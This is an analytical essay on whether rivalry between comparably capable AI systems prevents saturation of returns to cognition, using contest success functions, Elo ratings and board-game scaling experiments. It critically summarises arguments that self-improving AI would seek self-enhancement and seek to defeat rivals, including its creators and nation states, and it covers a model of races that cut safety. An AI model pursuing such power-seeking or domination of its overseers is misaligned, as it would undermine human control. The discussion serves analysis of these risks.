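# Whether rivalry among comparably capable AI systems keeps returns to cognition from saturating

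## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

Writers on artificial intelligence have long asked how far a goal-seeking machine would go in making itself smarter. One answer is that it would stop, or at least slow down, once it did its job well enough, because thinking takes time and computing power and most jobs benefit from only so much of it. Another answer is that rivalry between equals keeps better thinking valuable long after it has stopped helping with ordinary tasks. If a machine's job is to beat another that is about as good, no fixed level of skill is enough, because the skill it needs depends on its opponent, which may be improving too.

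Cognition here means the thinking an agent can apply to a problem, whether through better methods, more computation or more speed. Capability is how well the agent performs as a result of its cognition and other resources. The marginal return to cognition is how much better the agent achieves its goals with one more unit of cognition, and saturation is the point past which that return is close to zero.

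AI developers regularly see saturation in their own tests. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that the success rate on any one test usually follows an S-shaped curve, climbing from under 10% to over 90%, typically within six months to two years, and then flattening. Harder tests remain, so a model may still have plenty of room to improve after its score on one test flattens. A commenter on the post attributed the curve's shape largely to test designers, who do not release tests that models already pass and who make new ones hard enough to last a while.

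### A list of puzzles and a race

Suppose an agent has a list of a hundred puzzles and cares only about solving them. More cognition is useful while there are puzzles it can't solve. Once it has solved all hundred, more cognition gains it little or nothing, though it could still check its answers. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips and which then repeatedly tests whether it has made them. Each test is worth far less than the one before, but the agent continues as long as testing requires no sacrifice and it has nothing better to do. If testing required any real sacrifice, the agent would soon stop.

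The agent now races one opponent to solve a single puzzle and win a single prize. Each needs an hour on average, but luck spreads their times along a bell curve with a standard deviation of five minutes. The two are at parity, meaning equally capable, so each wins half the races. If one becomes a minute faster, it cuts its average solving time by less than 2%, but its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 55.6%, a gain worth more than a twentieth of the prize in expectation. An agent already twenty minutes faster than its opponent wins 99.8% of the time, and another minute adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. The numbers are invented, but they show that a contest is different because an agent's success depends on its capability relative to a rival's, so the value of a small gain depends on how close the rival is.

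If the opponent also saves a minute, both are back at 50%. The private return, which is what one rival gains by improving alone, was 5.6 percentage points. The collective return, which is what the rivals gain together if all of them improve, is zero, except that the prize is won a minute sooner, and both rivals used resources to save that minute.

### Self-improvement as a means to other ends

The thesis of instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect machines to seek better cognition. It holds that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate goals useful, among them staying in existence, acquiring resources and improving themselves. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early statement of it in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), where he argued that goal-seeking systems of any design would have "drives", meaning tendencies that are present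 unless something explicitly counteracts them. Self-improvement was one of the first he listed. His reason, which he gave to an audience of AI researchers in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), was that a system that makes its algorithms more efficient, or learns faster, will perform better for the whole of its future.

That reasoning doesn't involve rivals. Omohundro brings in competitors separately, to explain what pushes agents towards consistency. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its resources, and an adversary who notices can profit from it. Economic competition and natural selection therefore favour consistent agents, but they correct only the weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting. Omohundro thought a machine able to inspect its own workings would try to remove every weakness it could find,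 provided the repair didn't take too many resources. Without a live opponent, a weakness that nobody will ever exploit may not be worth repairing.

Bostrom is more explicit about when improvement stops being worthwhile. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. Knowledge and intelligence also take effort to acquire and capacity to store and run, and an agent may do better with less of both. In a note, Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, for which it has little further use. Like the puzzle-solver, the sea squirt has one hard problem, finding a rock, and needs to solve it only once.

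Bostrom's other extreme is an agent with fairly unbounded goals that is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Such an agent might gain a decisive advantage, and it would place a very high value on cognitive enhancement. This case already involves a kind of contest, but the first agent to reach superintelligence wins and the competition then ends.

A second note comes closer to the rivalry argument. It concerns a singleton, a single agent or order with no rival able to challenge it. Bostrom lists reasons why a superintelligent singleton might leave some technology undeveloped, such as having no use for it or needing too many resources to develop it. He then remarks that some present-day reasons for developing technology would not apply to a singleton, for example those "arising from unwanted arms races". This implies that agents with rivals have a reason to improve that an agent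 without rivals lacks, but Bostrom does not develop the point, and the note is about technology in general. He is also cautious about the effect of rivals elsewhere in the paper, so it would be a stretch to count him as a supporter of the argument. He says that agents competing with others of similar powers may find it not worth investing in more resources, for instance because the others have already taken everything within reach, and that strategic considerations complicate the whole picture in ways nobody yet understands.

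An agent can also have a reason to do something and not do it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that something would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that agents will pursue it, and objects that writers treat the first as if it established the second. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, the rivalry argument shows at most that an AI system with an equal rival would do better at its goals with more cognition. Whether it pursues more cognition depends on everything else it values.

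### Who the rivals would be

An argument about equal rivals needs a reason to expect that equal rivals will exist. Turchin and Denkenberger address this in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*. In their view, an AI whose goals span the Earth, or require its own long-term existence, will seek the means to defeat whoever stands in its way. They list the likely enemies as its creators, nation states, other teams building AI, other AIs, and hypothetical opponents such as a system that might appear later. They suspect that stopping the other teams would be more urgent than disarming states, because a fight against another AI may be much harder.

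Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if a thousand teams were to succeed at random times within a single year, about eight hours would separate the first AI from the second. They concede that most real teams work on narrow systems and are not in that race. What happens next depends on whether the capability gap between the leader and the follower grows or shrinks. They cite Bostrom as expecting it to grow, because further improvement becomes easier for the leader, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as expecting it to shrink, because intelligence may rise only with the logarithm of the effort put into it.

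Yampolskiy's law poses a problem for the rivalry argument. Suppose each doubling of accumulated effort adds one step of capability, and two systems put in effort at the same steady rate after unequal starts. The head start matters less over time, and the two approach parity, where small gains should matter most. But each step takes twice as much effort as the last, so the diminishing returns that bring the rivals level also make it harder for either to pull ahead.

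Turchin and Denkenberger also argue that a mind with any set of goals will either temporarily adopt the goals needed to dominate its rivals or lose to a rival that does. If so, competition would eliminate systems that decline to compete, and the inference from "useful" to "pursued" would be stronger than Thorstad allows. However, they offer no model of this process, which would work only if losing systems disappeared.

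They also quote at length from a 1959 novel by Stanisław Lem that contains most of the rivalry argument. One of its characters supposes that the nuclear arms race has reached its limit and only the brain of the command staff is left to improve, so each side builds a strategic computer. He compares the computers to chess machines, where a device that foresees ten moves always beats one that foresees eight or nine. He concludes that in the middle of an arms race, such a brain will first demand its own enlargement. This argument assumes that deeper foresight keeps winning however far ahead both sides already see, and that foreseeing one more move remains possible.

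### Naam's objection and Gwern's reply

The novelist Ramez Naam attacked the assumption about reach in two posts on fellow novelist Charlie Stross's blog in early 2014, though he was writing about runaway self-improvement and not about rivalry among AI systems. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam observes that the difficulty of interesting problems grows much faster than their size. In computational chemistry, even the fastest approximate methods need effort that grows with the square of the number of particles. Another writer, Hertling (2014), published a friendly rebuttal to the posts, *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*. He thought the question depended on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

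Suppose that designing intelligence is like that. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can then design a successor better than itself by a factor of √2, or about 40%. That successor, with a 40% advantage to work with, manages the square root of 1.4, or about 19%. The next gain is about 9%, and so on. Multiplied together, the gains are 2 to the power of ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and onwards, which never exceeds a doubling. (Naam's original post had the successor only 70% as intelligent as its designer, which is what comes of dividing by √2 where one should multiply.)

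Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, had already described a similar case, the "intelligence fizzle", as one of three scenarios in a discussion of what an AI gets back when it reinvests cognition in producing more cognition. In the fizzle, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a more recent study of the mathematics of that feedback loop, finds that growth that reaches infinity in finite time is harder to get than recent economic models suggest, while other kinds of faster-than-exponential growth remain possible.

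The arguments so far concern what it takes to produce capability. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern thinks Naam's case is weakest on a separate question, what rewards capability brings. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs the argument in eight steps. The important ones are that hard problems can be solved only at small sizes, so the best agent solves problems only slightly larger than the others do; that solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward; and that slightly larger rewards have small long-term consequences. Gwern disputes nearly every step, but the modern form of the rivalry argument comes from the reply about rewards, which is that small advantages have large consequences "particularly in competitive settings".

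The examples are mostly analogies from human affairs. A horse or an athlete wins by a fraction of a second. An extra 1% a year on investments is worth a billionaire's fortune. A shipping company that removed the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its planning would have a major advantage, because its profit margin is only a few per cent. Gwern also tells a fable in which two worms debate whether a creature with more neurons could be worth its food. The more imaginative worm suggests that a creature that solved mazes twice as fast might get all the rotting food at the end, not just twice as much.

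For machines, Gwern uses chess, comparing Komodo, probably the top program of 2016, with Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Komodo's Elo rating was 3358 and Carlsen's was about 2882. (Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the expected result of a game.) Komodo's expected score is 94% per game. Treating that as its chance of winning each game, Gwern finds that it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

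This shows how an edge accumulates, but Komodo is already so much stronger than Carlsen that it would gain little by improving. Raising its chance per game from 94% to 95% raises its chance of winning the match from 99.80% to 99.88%, so its return against Carlsen has saturated. If two players are equal and every game produces a winner, raising one player's chance per game from 50% to 52% raises its chance of winning a five-game match to nearly 54%, and a 101-game match to about 66%. Gwern's point therefore holds more narrowly than the essay states it, because repetition magnifies a small improvement only when the rival is close.

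Gwern separately answers Naam's point about how much computation is needed. Naam's calculations hold the amount of computation fixed, but a capable agent can get more. It can also settle for approximate solutions, which often take remarkably little computation. Researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, although finding the exact shortest route is a standard example of an intractable problem. This is a strong reply to Naam, but it fits the rivalry argument less well, because Gwern also notes that the last fraction of a percentage point can take enormous amounts of computation. An agent with a fixed task can do without that fraction, but it may be the only advantage left to gain over an equal that has the same approximation.

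### Three claims

Pulled apart, the argument that rivalry prevents saturation consists of three claims, and it needs all of them.

1. The probability of winning is steepest at parity, so that a small gain in capability shifts the odds more between equals than between unequal rivals.
2. It stays steep as both rivals rise, so that two very strong equals have as much to gain from a small improvement as two weak ones.
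3. Further capability can still be bought at a price the prize justifies.

The marginal return to cognition in a contest is a product:

value of the prize × change in the probability of winning per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of cognition

An agent has reason to buy more cognition while this product exceeds the price of a unit. If any one factor falls to nearly zero, the return saturates, however large the other two are. Gwern's examples illustrate how steeply the odds of winning change with capability when rivals are evenly matched. Naam doesn't dispute that steepness and objects instead to the last factor, the capability that each unit of cognition yields. Neither writer examines how the odds behave when both sides are already extremely good. That depends partly on whether the odds follow the ratio of the two capabilities or the difference between them. It also depends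 on the game, since two flawless players have nothing to gain from further thought if perfect play leads to a draw.

The product measures a private return, assuming the rival does not improve. But a rival with the same incentive will improve too, and when both have improved by the same amount, the odds are back where they started and both have used up resources. The collective return is positive only if the added cognition is useful for something besides beating the other side, or if the contest itself produces something of value, as a race to cure a disease would. So the marginal return at parity can be high even if both rivals would prefer that neither had begun. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2026) raises a separate doubt about whether AI systems would want to improve themselves at all.

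## Is a small gain worth most between equal rivals?

Between two rivals, a small gain in capability is worth most when they are equal, as long as capability is measured on a scale where equal steps multiply the odds of winning by equal factors, as Elo ratings do. Computing power and money need not work this way. If gains are measured in those units, the most valuable one may come well before parity, or a gain at parity may be worth less as both sides grow.

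### The logistic curve

A contest success function is a formula for each rival's probability of winning, given all the rivals' capabilities or efforts. The easiest one to derive starts from odds, the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. An agent that wins three contests in four has odds of 3 to 1.

Suppose each unit of capability that an agent gains on its rival doubles its odds of winning. At parity the odds are 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. A lead of one unit makes them 2 to 1 (66.7%), two units 4 to 1 (80%), and three units 8 to 1 (88.9%). The first unit therefore adds nearly 17 percentage points, the second about 13 and the third about 9.

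Doubling is only an example. Write p for the probability of winning, d for the capability gap, and e^k for the factor by which one unit of capability multiplies the odds:

p / (1 − p) = e^(kd)

Solving for p gives the logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−kd))

To find its slope, take logarithms of the first equation, which gives ln p − ln(1 − p) = kd. A small increase in p raises the left-hand side by that increase times 1/p + 1/(1 − p), a sum equal to 1 / [p(1 − p)]. The right-hand side rises by k for each unit of capability. So:

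increase in p per unit of capability = k × p × (1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at even odds, 0.09 when one side wins 90% of the time, and about 0.01 when it wins 99%. It appears because more capability can change a result only where luck leaves the result open. If two agents met twice under the same conditions, the chance of different winners would be 2p(1 − p), which is highest when the agents are equals.

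Elo ratings use the same curve with a different base. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

The expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it equals the probability of winning only in games that can't be drawn.

| Rating lead | Expected score | Gain from 10 more points |
|---|---|---|
| −400 | 9.1% | 0.49 percentage points |
| −200 | 24.0% | 1.07 |
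| 0 | 50.0% | 1.44 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 1.04 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 0.46 |
| 800 | 99.0% | 0.05 |

Ten extra Elo points raise a player's expected score by about 1.4 percentage points when the two players are equally rated and by about 0.5 when they are 400 points apart, whether the stronger or the weaker player gains them. In Gwern's pairing of Komodo with Carlsen, who are 476 points apart, ten more points would raise the program's expected score by about 0.3 percentage points.

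### The bend at parity

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that on this curve, at any given gap, the next small gain is worth as much to the side that is behind as to the side that is ahead. As gains accumulate, a laggard's return grows until it catches up, because each gain moves it towards the steep part of the curve, while a leader's return saturates because each gain moves it further from that part. A player 400 Elo points behind that catches up goes from 9% to 50%, a gain of 41 percentage points. If the leader adds 400 points to its lead instead, it goes from 91% to 99%, a gain of 8.

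Hirshleifer chose the curve partly for this bend, because he thought it matched warfare, where an army gains enormously by going from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, likewise reads accounts of military practice as implying that extra troops bring increasing returns to the outnumbered side and declining returns to the larger side. This is only an analogy for AI systems, and even for armies the bend isn't always at equal numbers. Hirshleifer cites T. N. Dupuy's study of fighting between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, in which the bend was slightly away from equal forces. Dupuy attributed this to German units being more effective, man for man.

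Dupuy's case matters for the argument because "equal" can mean equal resources or an equal chance of winning, and the two differ when one side uses its resources better. Economists handle this by giving each side a weight. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya survey such formulas in *Contest Functions*. In the simplest, a side with twice its rival's weight wins two-thirds of the time when both make the same effort. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) extends the standard derivation to contestants who each turn effort into success in their own way. A logistic curve is always steepest where the odds are even, so two AI systems with the same computing power but unequal algorithms would not be at its steepest point.

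### Ratios and differences

The logistic curve belongs to the difference form, in which only the difference between the two sides' capabilities matters. If both sides gain 50 units, the odds stay the same. The main alternative is the ratio form, in which x is the agent's capability and y its rival's:

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

Under this formula, the odds stay the same if both sides double their capability. Gordon Tullock popularized it in 1980 with a model of rent-seeking, which is spending resources to win privileges such as a government-protected monopoly. Jia and colleagues mention a 1958 model of advertising budgets that already used it. The exponent m determines how strongly the result depends on the ratio. With m = 1, the contest is a lottery in which each side holds tickets in proportion to its capability. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) proposes this lottery for electronic warfare,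 where a countermeasure against jamming works more often with more resources but may still fail in any one engagement.

*Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives both forms from short lists of assumptions. The key assumption is that the result between any two contestants doesn't depend on what a third one does. The ratio form follows if multiplying everyone's effort by the same number also leaves the chances of winning unchanged, and the difference form follows if adding the same amount to everyone's effort does so instead.

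The two forms disagree about where a small gain is worth most. The slope of the ratio form is:

increase in p per unit of capability = (m / x) × p × (1 − p)

The extra division by x moves the steepest point away from parity. If the rival has 100 units and m = 1, an agent starting from nothing gains about one percentage point from its first unit. At parity a unit adds a quarter of a point, and at 200 units it adds about a ninth. The curve is steepest at zero and keeps flattening through parity and beyond.

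A larger m restores some of the bend, but the curve is never steepest exactly at parity. Hirshleifer worked out that for m above 1 it is steepest where the chance of winning is (m − 1)/2m. With m = 2 that is a 25% chance, which an agent reaches at about 58 units against the rival's 100. With m = 3 it is a one-third chance at 79 units, and with m = 10 a 45% chance at 98. The ratio form therefore behaves much like the logistic curve only when small differences in ratio decide almost everything. Under the ratio form, a unit is also worth more to whichever side has less. With m = 1 and the sides at 50 and 100, one more unit adds 0.44 percentage points to the weaker side's chance of winning and 0.22 to the stronger side's.

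At parity the ratio form's slope is m/(4x), which is a serious problem for the claim that two very strong equals have as much to gain from a small improvement as two weak ones. When both sides go from 100 units to 200, the odds remain even, but the value of one more unit halves. When both reach 1,000, it is a tenth of what it was at 100.

### The same contest on two scales

Jia and colleagues note that the ratio and logistic forms are identical up to a logarithm. Since x^m equals e^(m ln x), measuring capability by ln x instead of x turns the ratio form into the logistic curve, with m in place of k. The slope on that logarithmic scale is m × p(1 − p), which is greatest at parity, and its value there is the same however strong the rivals are. When m = 1, a 1% improvement at parity adds about a quarter of a percentage point to p, whether the two sides have 100 units each or a million.

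So in the same contest, strong equals gain as much as weak ones from a 1% improvement, but less from one extra unit. For an agent, the return at parity doesn't fade if a 1% improvement takes the same resources at every level, but it halves whenever both sides double if each extra unit takes the same resources.

In an invented example, two game-playing programs each gain 100 Elo points whenever their computing power doubles, and both run on 1,000 processors. Ten extra processors give one of them 1.4 Elo points, which raise its expected score by about 0.2 percentage points. After both have moved to 2,000 processors, ten more give it only 0.7 Elo points and raise its expected score by about 0.1 percentage points. An Elo point at parity is worth the same as before, but ten processors now add fewer of them. This is a difference-form contest when measured in ratings and a ratio-form contest, with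 m of about 0.83, when measured in processors. If the price of processors halved in the meantime, the same money would still buy the same improvement.

The example has the same form as the law that Turchin and Denkenberger attribute to Yampolskiy, in which intelligence rises with the logarithm of effort. If that law holds and intelligence is measured on an Elo-like scale, then the ratio form applies to effort, so returns at parity fall as effort rises.

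Theory gives some guidance on which scale to expect. Hirshleifer associated the ratio form with nearly ideal conditions, such as full information and a battlefield without hiding places, and the difference form with conditions in which the weaker side can take refuge and the winner gets tired or distracted. One of his reasons was that under the ratio form, a side that makes no effort gets nothing, however little its opponent does. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, reports no consensus about which form is more plausible, but notes that the difference form can result if luck adds something to each side's performance, while the ratio form can result if luck multiplies it.

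In the puzzle race from earlier, saving one minute out of an hour was worth 5.6 percentage points between equals. If both become twice as fast, their average time falls to 30 minutes. If luck shrinks in proportion, to a standard deviation of two and a half minutes, the same percentage improvement is still worth 5.6 points. If the standard deviation stays at five minutes because luck comes from something unrelated to skill, such as network delays, the improvement is worth only 2.8 points. As equal rivals get faster, they keep the full incentive to improve only if luck shrinks in proportion to their times.

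It is hard to tell which case holds, even in human contests. Jia and colleagues note that researchers generally can't observe effort and have to use stand-ins such as troop numbers or casualties.

### How much luck there is

Luck also determines how steep the curve is. Replacing k in the logistic curve with 1/σ, where σ measures the noise in the result, gives a slope of 1/(4σ) at parity. Doubling the noise therefore halves the value of a small gain between equals.

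*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses this version in a model of two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence. The model is about governments, so it applies here by analogy, but its formulas quantify the effect. A state that races, accepting lower safety, gets a boost equal to 0.15 units of capability over a rival that pauses. For a state at parity, that boost raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 82% when the noise, σ, is 0.1, but only to about 68% when σ is 0.2. For a state already half a unit ahead, with σ at 0.1, the same boost raises the chance from 99.3% to 99.8%. The paper accordingly finds that the temptation to cut corners on safety is strongest when the two states are about equally capable.

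More noise makes a small gain in capability worth less between equal rivals, but it can make the same gain worth more between unequal ones. The probability of winning rises from near 0% to near 100% as an agent goes from far behind to far ahead, and noise spreads that rise over a wider range of gaps. The agent with a twenty-minute lead in the puzzle race gained almost nothing from one more minute. If the standard deviation were ten minutes instead of five, it would gain a full percentage point, because its opponent would still get lucky fairly often.

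In the limiting case, where luck plays no part, the stronger side always wins. In F. W. Lanchester's early equations of combat, for example, the larger force (adjusted for fighting effectiveness) is certain of victory. The smallest advantage over an equal is then worth the whole prize, and any further advantage is worth nothing. The same is true of Lem's chess machines, where ten moves of foresight always beat nine. Getting ahead would be worth almost any sacrifice to such a machine, but being far ahead would be no use unless its rival might soon improve.

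The shape of the luck's distribution matters less than the amount of luck, at least near parity. Bell-curve luck and the slightly different kind behind the logistic curve give such similar predictions that psychologists comparing them in the 1960s came to opposite conclusions within a year of each other. According to a later survey that Jia and colleagues cite, telling the two apart would take an unrealistic amount of data. Far from parity, the predictions differ. If the puzzle race followed a logistic curve with the same steepness at parity, the agent with the twenty-minute lead would gain about 0.2 percentage points from its next minute, more than twice what the bell curve gives. Data from close contests therefore can't settle how completely a dominant agent's return has saturated.

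### More than two rivals

Both forms extend to any number of contestants. Each one's chance is its own term divided by the sum of everybody's terms, where the term is x^m in the ratio form and e^(kx) in the difference form. With n equal rivals each wins with probability 1/n, and p(1 − p) becomes:

(1/n) × (1 − 1/n) = (n − 1) / n²

This is 0.25 for two rivals, 0.09 for ten and about 0.01 for a hundred. On an Elo-like scale, a ten-point gain adds 1.4 percentage points to the chance of winning against one equal rival, but less than 0.06 in a field of a hundred. If the prize stays the same size, the incentive to make a small improvement nearly disappears when there are many rivals.

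In a large field, equal agents are also no longer at the steepest part of the curve. The curve is still steepest where p is one half, but each of a hundred equal agents starts at 1%, near the bottom of the S. To reach the steepest point, an agent would have to be as likely to win as all the others together, which takes a lead of about 800 points over each of them. Until then, each gain of the same size raises its chance of winning by more than the one before. Such an agent has little reason to make one small improvement and may have a strong reason to attempt an enormous one. A race among many equal AI systems could therefore reward gambling on breakthroughs, while a race between two rewards small improvements.

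These figures rest on the assumption that third parties don't affect the odds between any two contestants. Jia and colleagues report research suggesting that it fails in many real contests. For instance, if two of the hundred systems were near-copies that tended to succeed and fail together, counting them as separate rivals would overstate the competition.

### Many rounds for one prize

Repetition, by contrast, makes a small gain worth more. A player with a 52% chance of winning each game has about a 66% chance of winning a match of 101 games and about a 90% chance over 1,001, because the small edge adds up while good and bad luck increasingly cancel out. Between equal rivals, the value of a small gain grows roughly with the square root of the number of games, so it doubles when the match is four times as long. Ten Elo points add 1.4 percentage points to the chance of winning a single game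 and about 11 to the chance of winning a match of 101.

Playing more games has the same effect as reducing noise, so it also makes further improvement worth less to whoever is ahead. An agent that wins 60% of single games already wins 98% of 101-game matches. Improving from 60% to 62% in single games adds little more than one percentage point to its chance of winning the match, while improving from 50% to 52% adds nearly 16.

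The magnification also requires that a single prize go to whoever wins most of the games. If each game carries its own small prize, an edge of two percentage points yields only about two extra prizes per hundred games. The same is true of a trading program paid on each trade, unless its profits compound or a slightly better record wins it all the customers.

A single contest can contain many rounds. Gwern compares long tasks to a leaky pipeline, where an agent may blunder at every step. A player who blunders on 1% of moves has a 67% chance of getting through 40 moves cleanly, and halving the error rate raises that chance to 82%. But for a player who blunders on only 0.01% of moves, halving the error rate raises the chance from 99.6% to 99.8%. Small gains add up to large ones only if there are mistakes left to remove, and two nearly flawless players may draw.

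### What one more unit of spending returns

Steepness is only one factor in the marginal return. With the rival standing still, the net return on one more unit of spending is:

prize × slope × capability gained per unit spent − cost of the unit

With Hirshleifer's numbers, the logistic curve has k = 0.04, each unit of effort costs 1 and adds one unit of capability, and the rival makes no effort. The curve is steepest at parity, where its slope is 0.01. If the prize is worth 100, the first unit of effort returns 0.01 × 100 = 1, which only covers its cost, so there is nothing to gain by improving even at parity. Ewerhart states the general rule that below a threshold prize, here 4/k = 100, every unit of effort loses money whatever the rival does. Even perfect parity therefore does not prevent saturation when the stakes are small or the contest is noisy.

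If the prize is worth 400, four times the threshold, the agent should keep going until it leads by about 66 units and has a 93.3% chance of winning. If the prize is worth 1,600, sixteen times the threshold, it should keep going until it leads by about 103 units and has a 98.4% chance. Quadrupling the prize from 400 to 1,600 therefore increases the lead by only a little more than half, because the slope falls quickly once an agent is ahead.

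In the ratio form, the return on one more unit of spending at parity depends on how much both rivals have already spent. Let the prize be worth 100, let m = 1, and let capability equal total spending. If each rival has spent 10, one more unit returns 100/(4 × 10) = 2.5 to whichever rival spends it, before subtracting the unit spent. If each has spent 25, it returns 1, which only matches the unit spent. At 50 each, it returns 0.5, although the odds are still even.

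## Do machine players keep gaining from extra computation, or do they end in draws?

Over a wide range, each doubling of computation raises a game-playing program's rating by a fairly steady amount, so a program can beat an otherwise equal opponent by using more computation. The gains shrink as play approaches perfection, and then stop. The best chess programs are now so close to perfect play that they draw almost every game with each other, unless one side is given an advantage at the start.

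Board and card games are the best test of the formulas, because researchers know how much computation each player had and can repeat a contest thousands of times. The players are also machines, so the results apply more directly to rival AI systems than evidence about armies or advertisers does. But these machines are narrow, and neither player can change the rules of the game.

### What twice the computation is worth

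In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The game can't end in a draw. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing against itself. Snapshots of these models then played each other about 700 million times. On every board, the best rating achievable with a given amount of training computation was flat while play was no better than random, then rose by a constant amount with each doubling of computation, and levelled off at perfect play.

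On the climb, ten times the computation added about 500 Elo points. Jones's rule of thumb is that a player with twice its opponent's computation wins about two-thirds of the time. A toy model gives the same odds: each player draws one random number per unit of computation, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other draws 100, the first wins two-thirds of the time. This is the lottery described earlier, the ratio form with m = 1. Jones speculates that playing Hex might amount to picking the best strategy from a pool whose size depends on computation, but says the resemblance may be a coincidence.

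The rule of thumb doesn't quite match Jones's own measurement. In the ratio form, ten times the computation multiplies the odds by 10^m, and 400 Elo points multiply them by ten, so m is the number of points gained per tenfold increase divided by 400, which is 1.25 for Hex. Doubling the computation then adds 150 points and gives a 70% chance of winning, whereas the rule's two-thirds chance would take only 120 points. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) notes the discrepancy and puts the Hex exponent at about 1.3.

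Neumann and Gros had run a similar experiment on Connect Four and on Pentago, where players try to line up five tokens on a board whose quarters rotate. Pentago offers up to 288 moves per turn and Connect Four at most seven, yet m was 0.55 for both. Neumann and Gros don't know why extra computation helps so much more in Hex. The reason may be the game itself, or that Jones made the neural networks both deeper and wider, while they only made theirs wider.

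| | Elo points per doubling | m | Expected score with twice the opponent's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 150 | 1.25 | 70% |
| Toy model with random numbers | 120 | 1 | 67% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 66 | 0.55 | 59% |

A Hex program needs about 3% more computation to raise its expected score against an equal by one percentage point, and a Connect Four program needs about 7% more. These percentages stay the same for as long as extra computation improves play, so here again each doubling adds the same Elo but each additional machine adds less than the last. To gain that point, a Hex program needs about three more machines if both players trained on 100, and about 320 more if both trained on 10,000.

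Under the measured exponents, an extra machine improves a player's chance of winning most when the player has far less computation than its rival. With m = 1.25, the gain is largest for a player that has about 17% of its rival's computation and wins one game in ten. With m = 0.55, it is largest for a player that has almost no computation.

A rival that can't retrain can instead use more computation during play. Jones found that a Hex program could match one trained with ten times as much computation by using about fifteen times as much while playing.

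Extra resources can also make a player worse. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained AlphaZero programs on checkers and the board game Oware, and found that past a certain size, larger networks played worse. They hadn't reached perfect play, because Oware programs trained with different settings achieved higher ratings. Neumann and Gros's explanation is that the networks learn the most common positions first. Games of checkers and Oware converge on a small set of endings, so some late positions come up very often, unlike in Connect Four, where the possible positions keep branching out and any particular late position is rare. The larger networks improved on these common late positions at the expense of early positions that matter more. This looks like a fault in the training method, which a better method could avoid. Until somebody finds one, the last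 factor in the product, capability gained per unit of cognition, is negative for these larger networks.

### A straight line or an exponential

The computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue that machine intelligence will not explode. In a 2018 post for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, he noted that the ratings of chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while their computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing better machines is like chess, a machine's rate of self-improvement would grow only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence would then grow with time T like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. Felten said nobody could be sure that machine design works this way, but he found it very plausible.

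His conclusion depends on treating Elo as the natural measure of a chess program's achievement. Steady Elo gains mean exponential growth in a program's odds against a fixed opponent, so three decades of chess look like compounding success against such an opponent. But a program whose rival improves at the same pace has used exponentially growing inputs only to keep its odds even.

Felten's point about inputs still holds after the change of scale. Each step required a larger increase in computing power than the one before, and chess programs kept improving because computing power, by his figures, grew 60% a year under Moore's law.

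### Stockfish against its older self

In current chess engines, even the gain per doubling of computation falls as both sides think for longer. *Useful data*, a collection of test results from the developers of Stockfish, an open-source engine that has won the last twelve seasons of the leading computer tournament, gives figures for a 1% increase in speed. The increase is worth about 2.1 Elo points when each side has ten seconds for the game (plus a tenth of a second per move), and about 1.4 points, a third less, when each side has a minute.

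The same collection includes more recent results from matches between Stockfish 14 (2021) and Stockfish 17 (2024), in which the older version sometimes got extra time. The testers started games from prepared openings, either balanced or deliberately favouring one colour, and played each opening twice, swapping colours.

| Stockfish 17's time | Openings | Its lead when Stockfish 14 has equal time | 4 times as long | 8 times as long |
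|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | balanced | 108 | 11 | −15 |
| 10 seconds | unbalanced | 165 | 42 | −18 |
| 1 minute | balanced | 72 | 19 | 7 |
| 1 minute | unbalanced | 164 | 88 | 46 |

With balanced openings, eight times as much computation raised the older version's rating by 123 Elo points in the ten-second games but only 64 in the one-minute games. The gain per doubling fell from 41 points to 21.

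Better software also adds fewer rating points at longer time controls. In the Computer Chess Index (2026) ratings, Stockfish gained 395 points from version 11 (January 2020) to version 18 (January 2026) at the shortest time control, but 225 at the longest.

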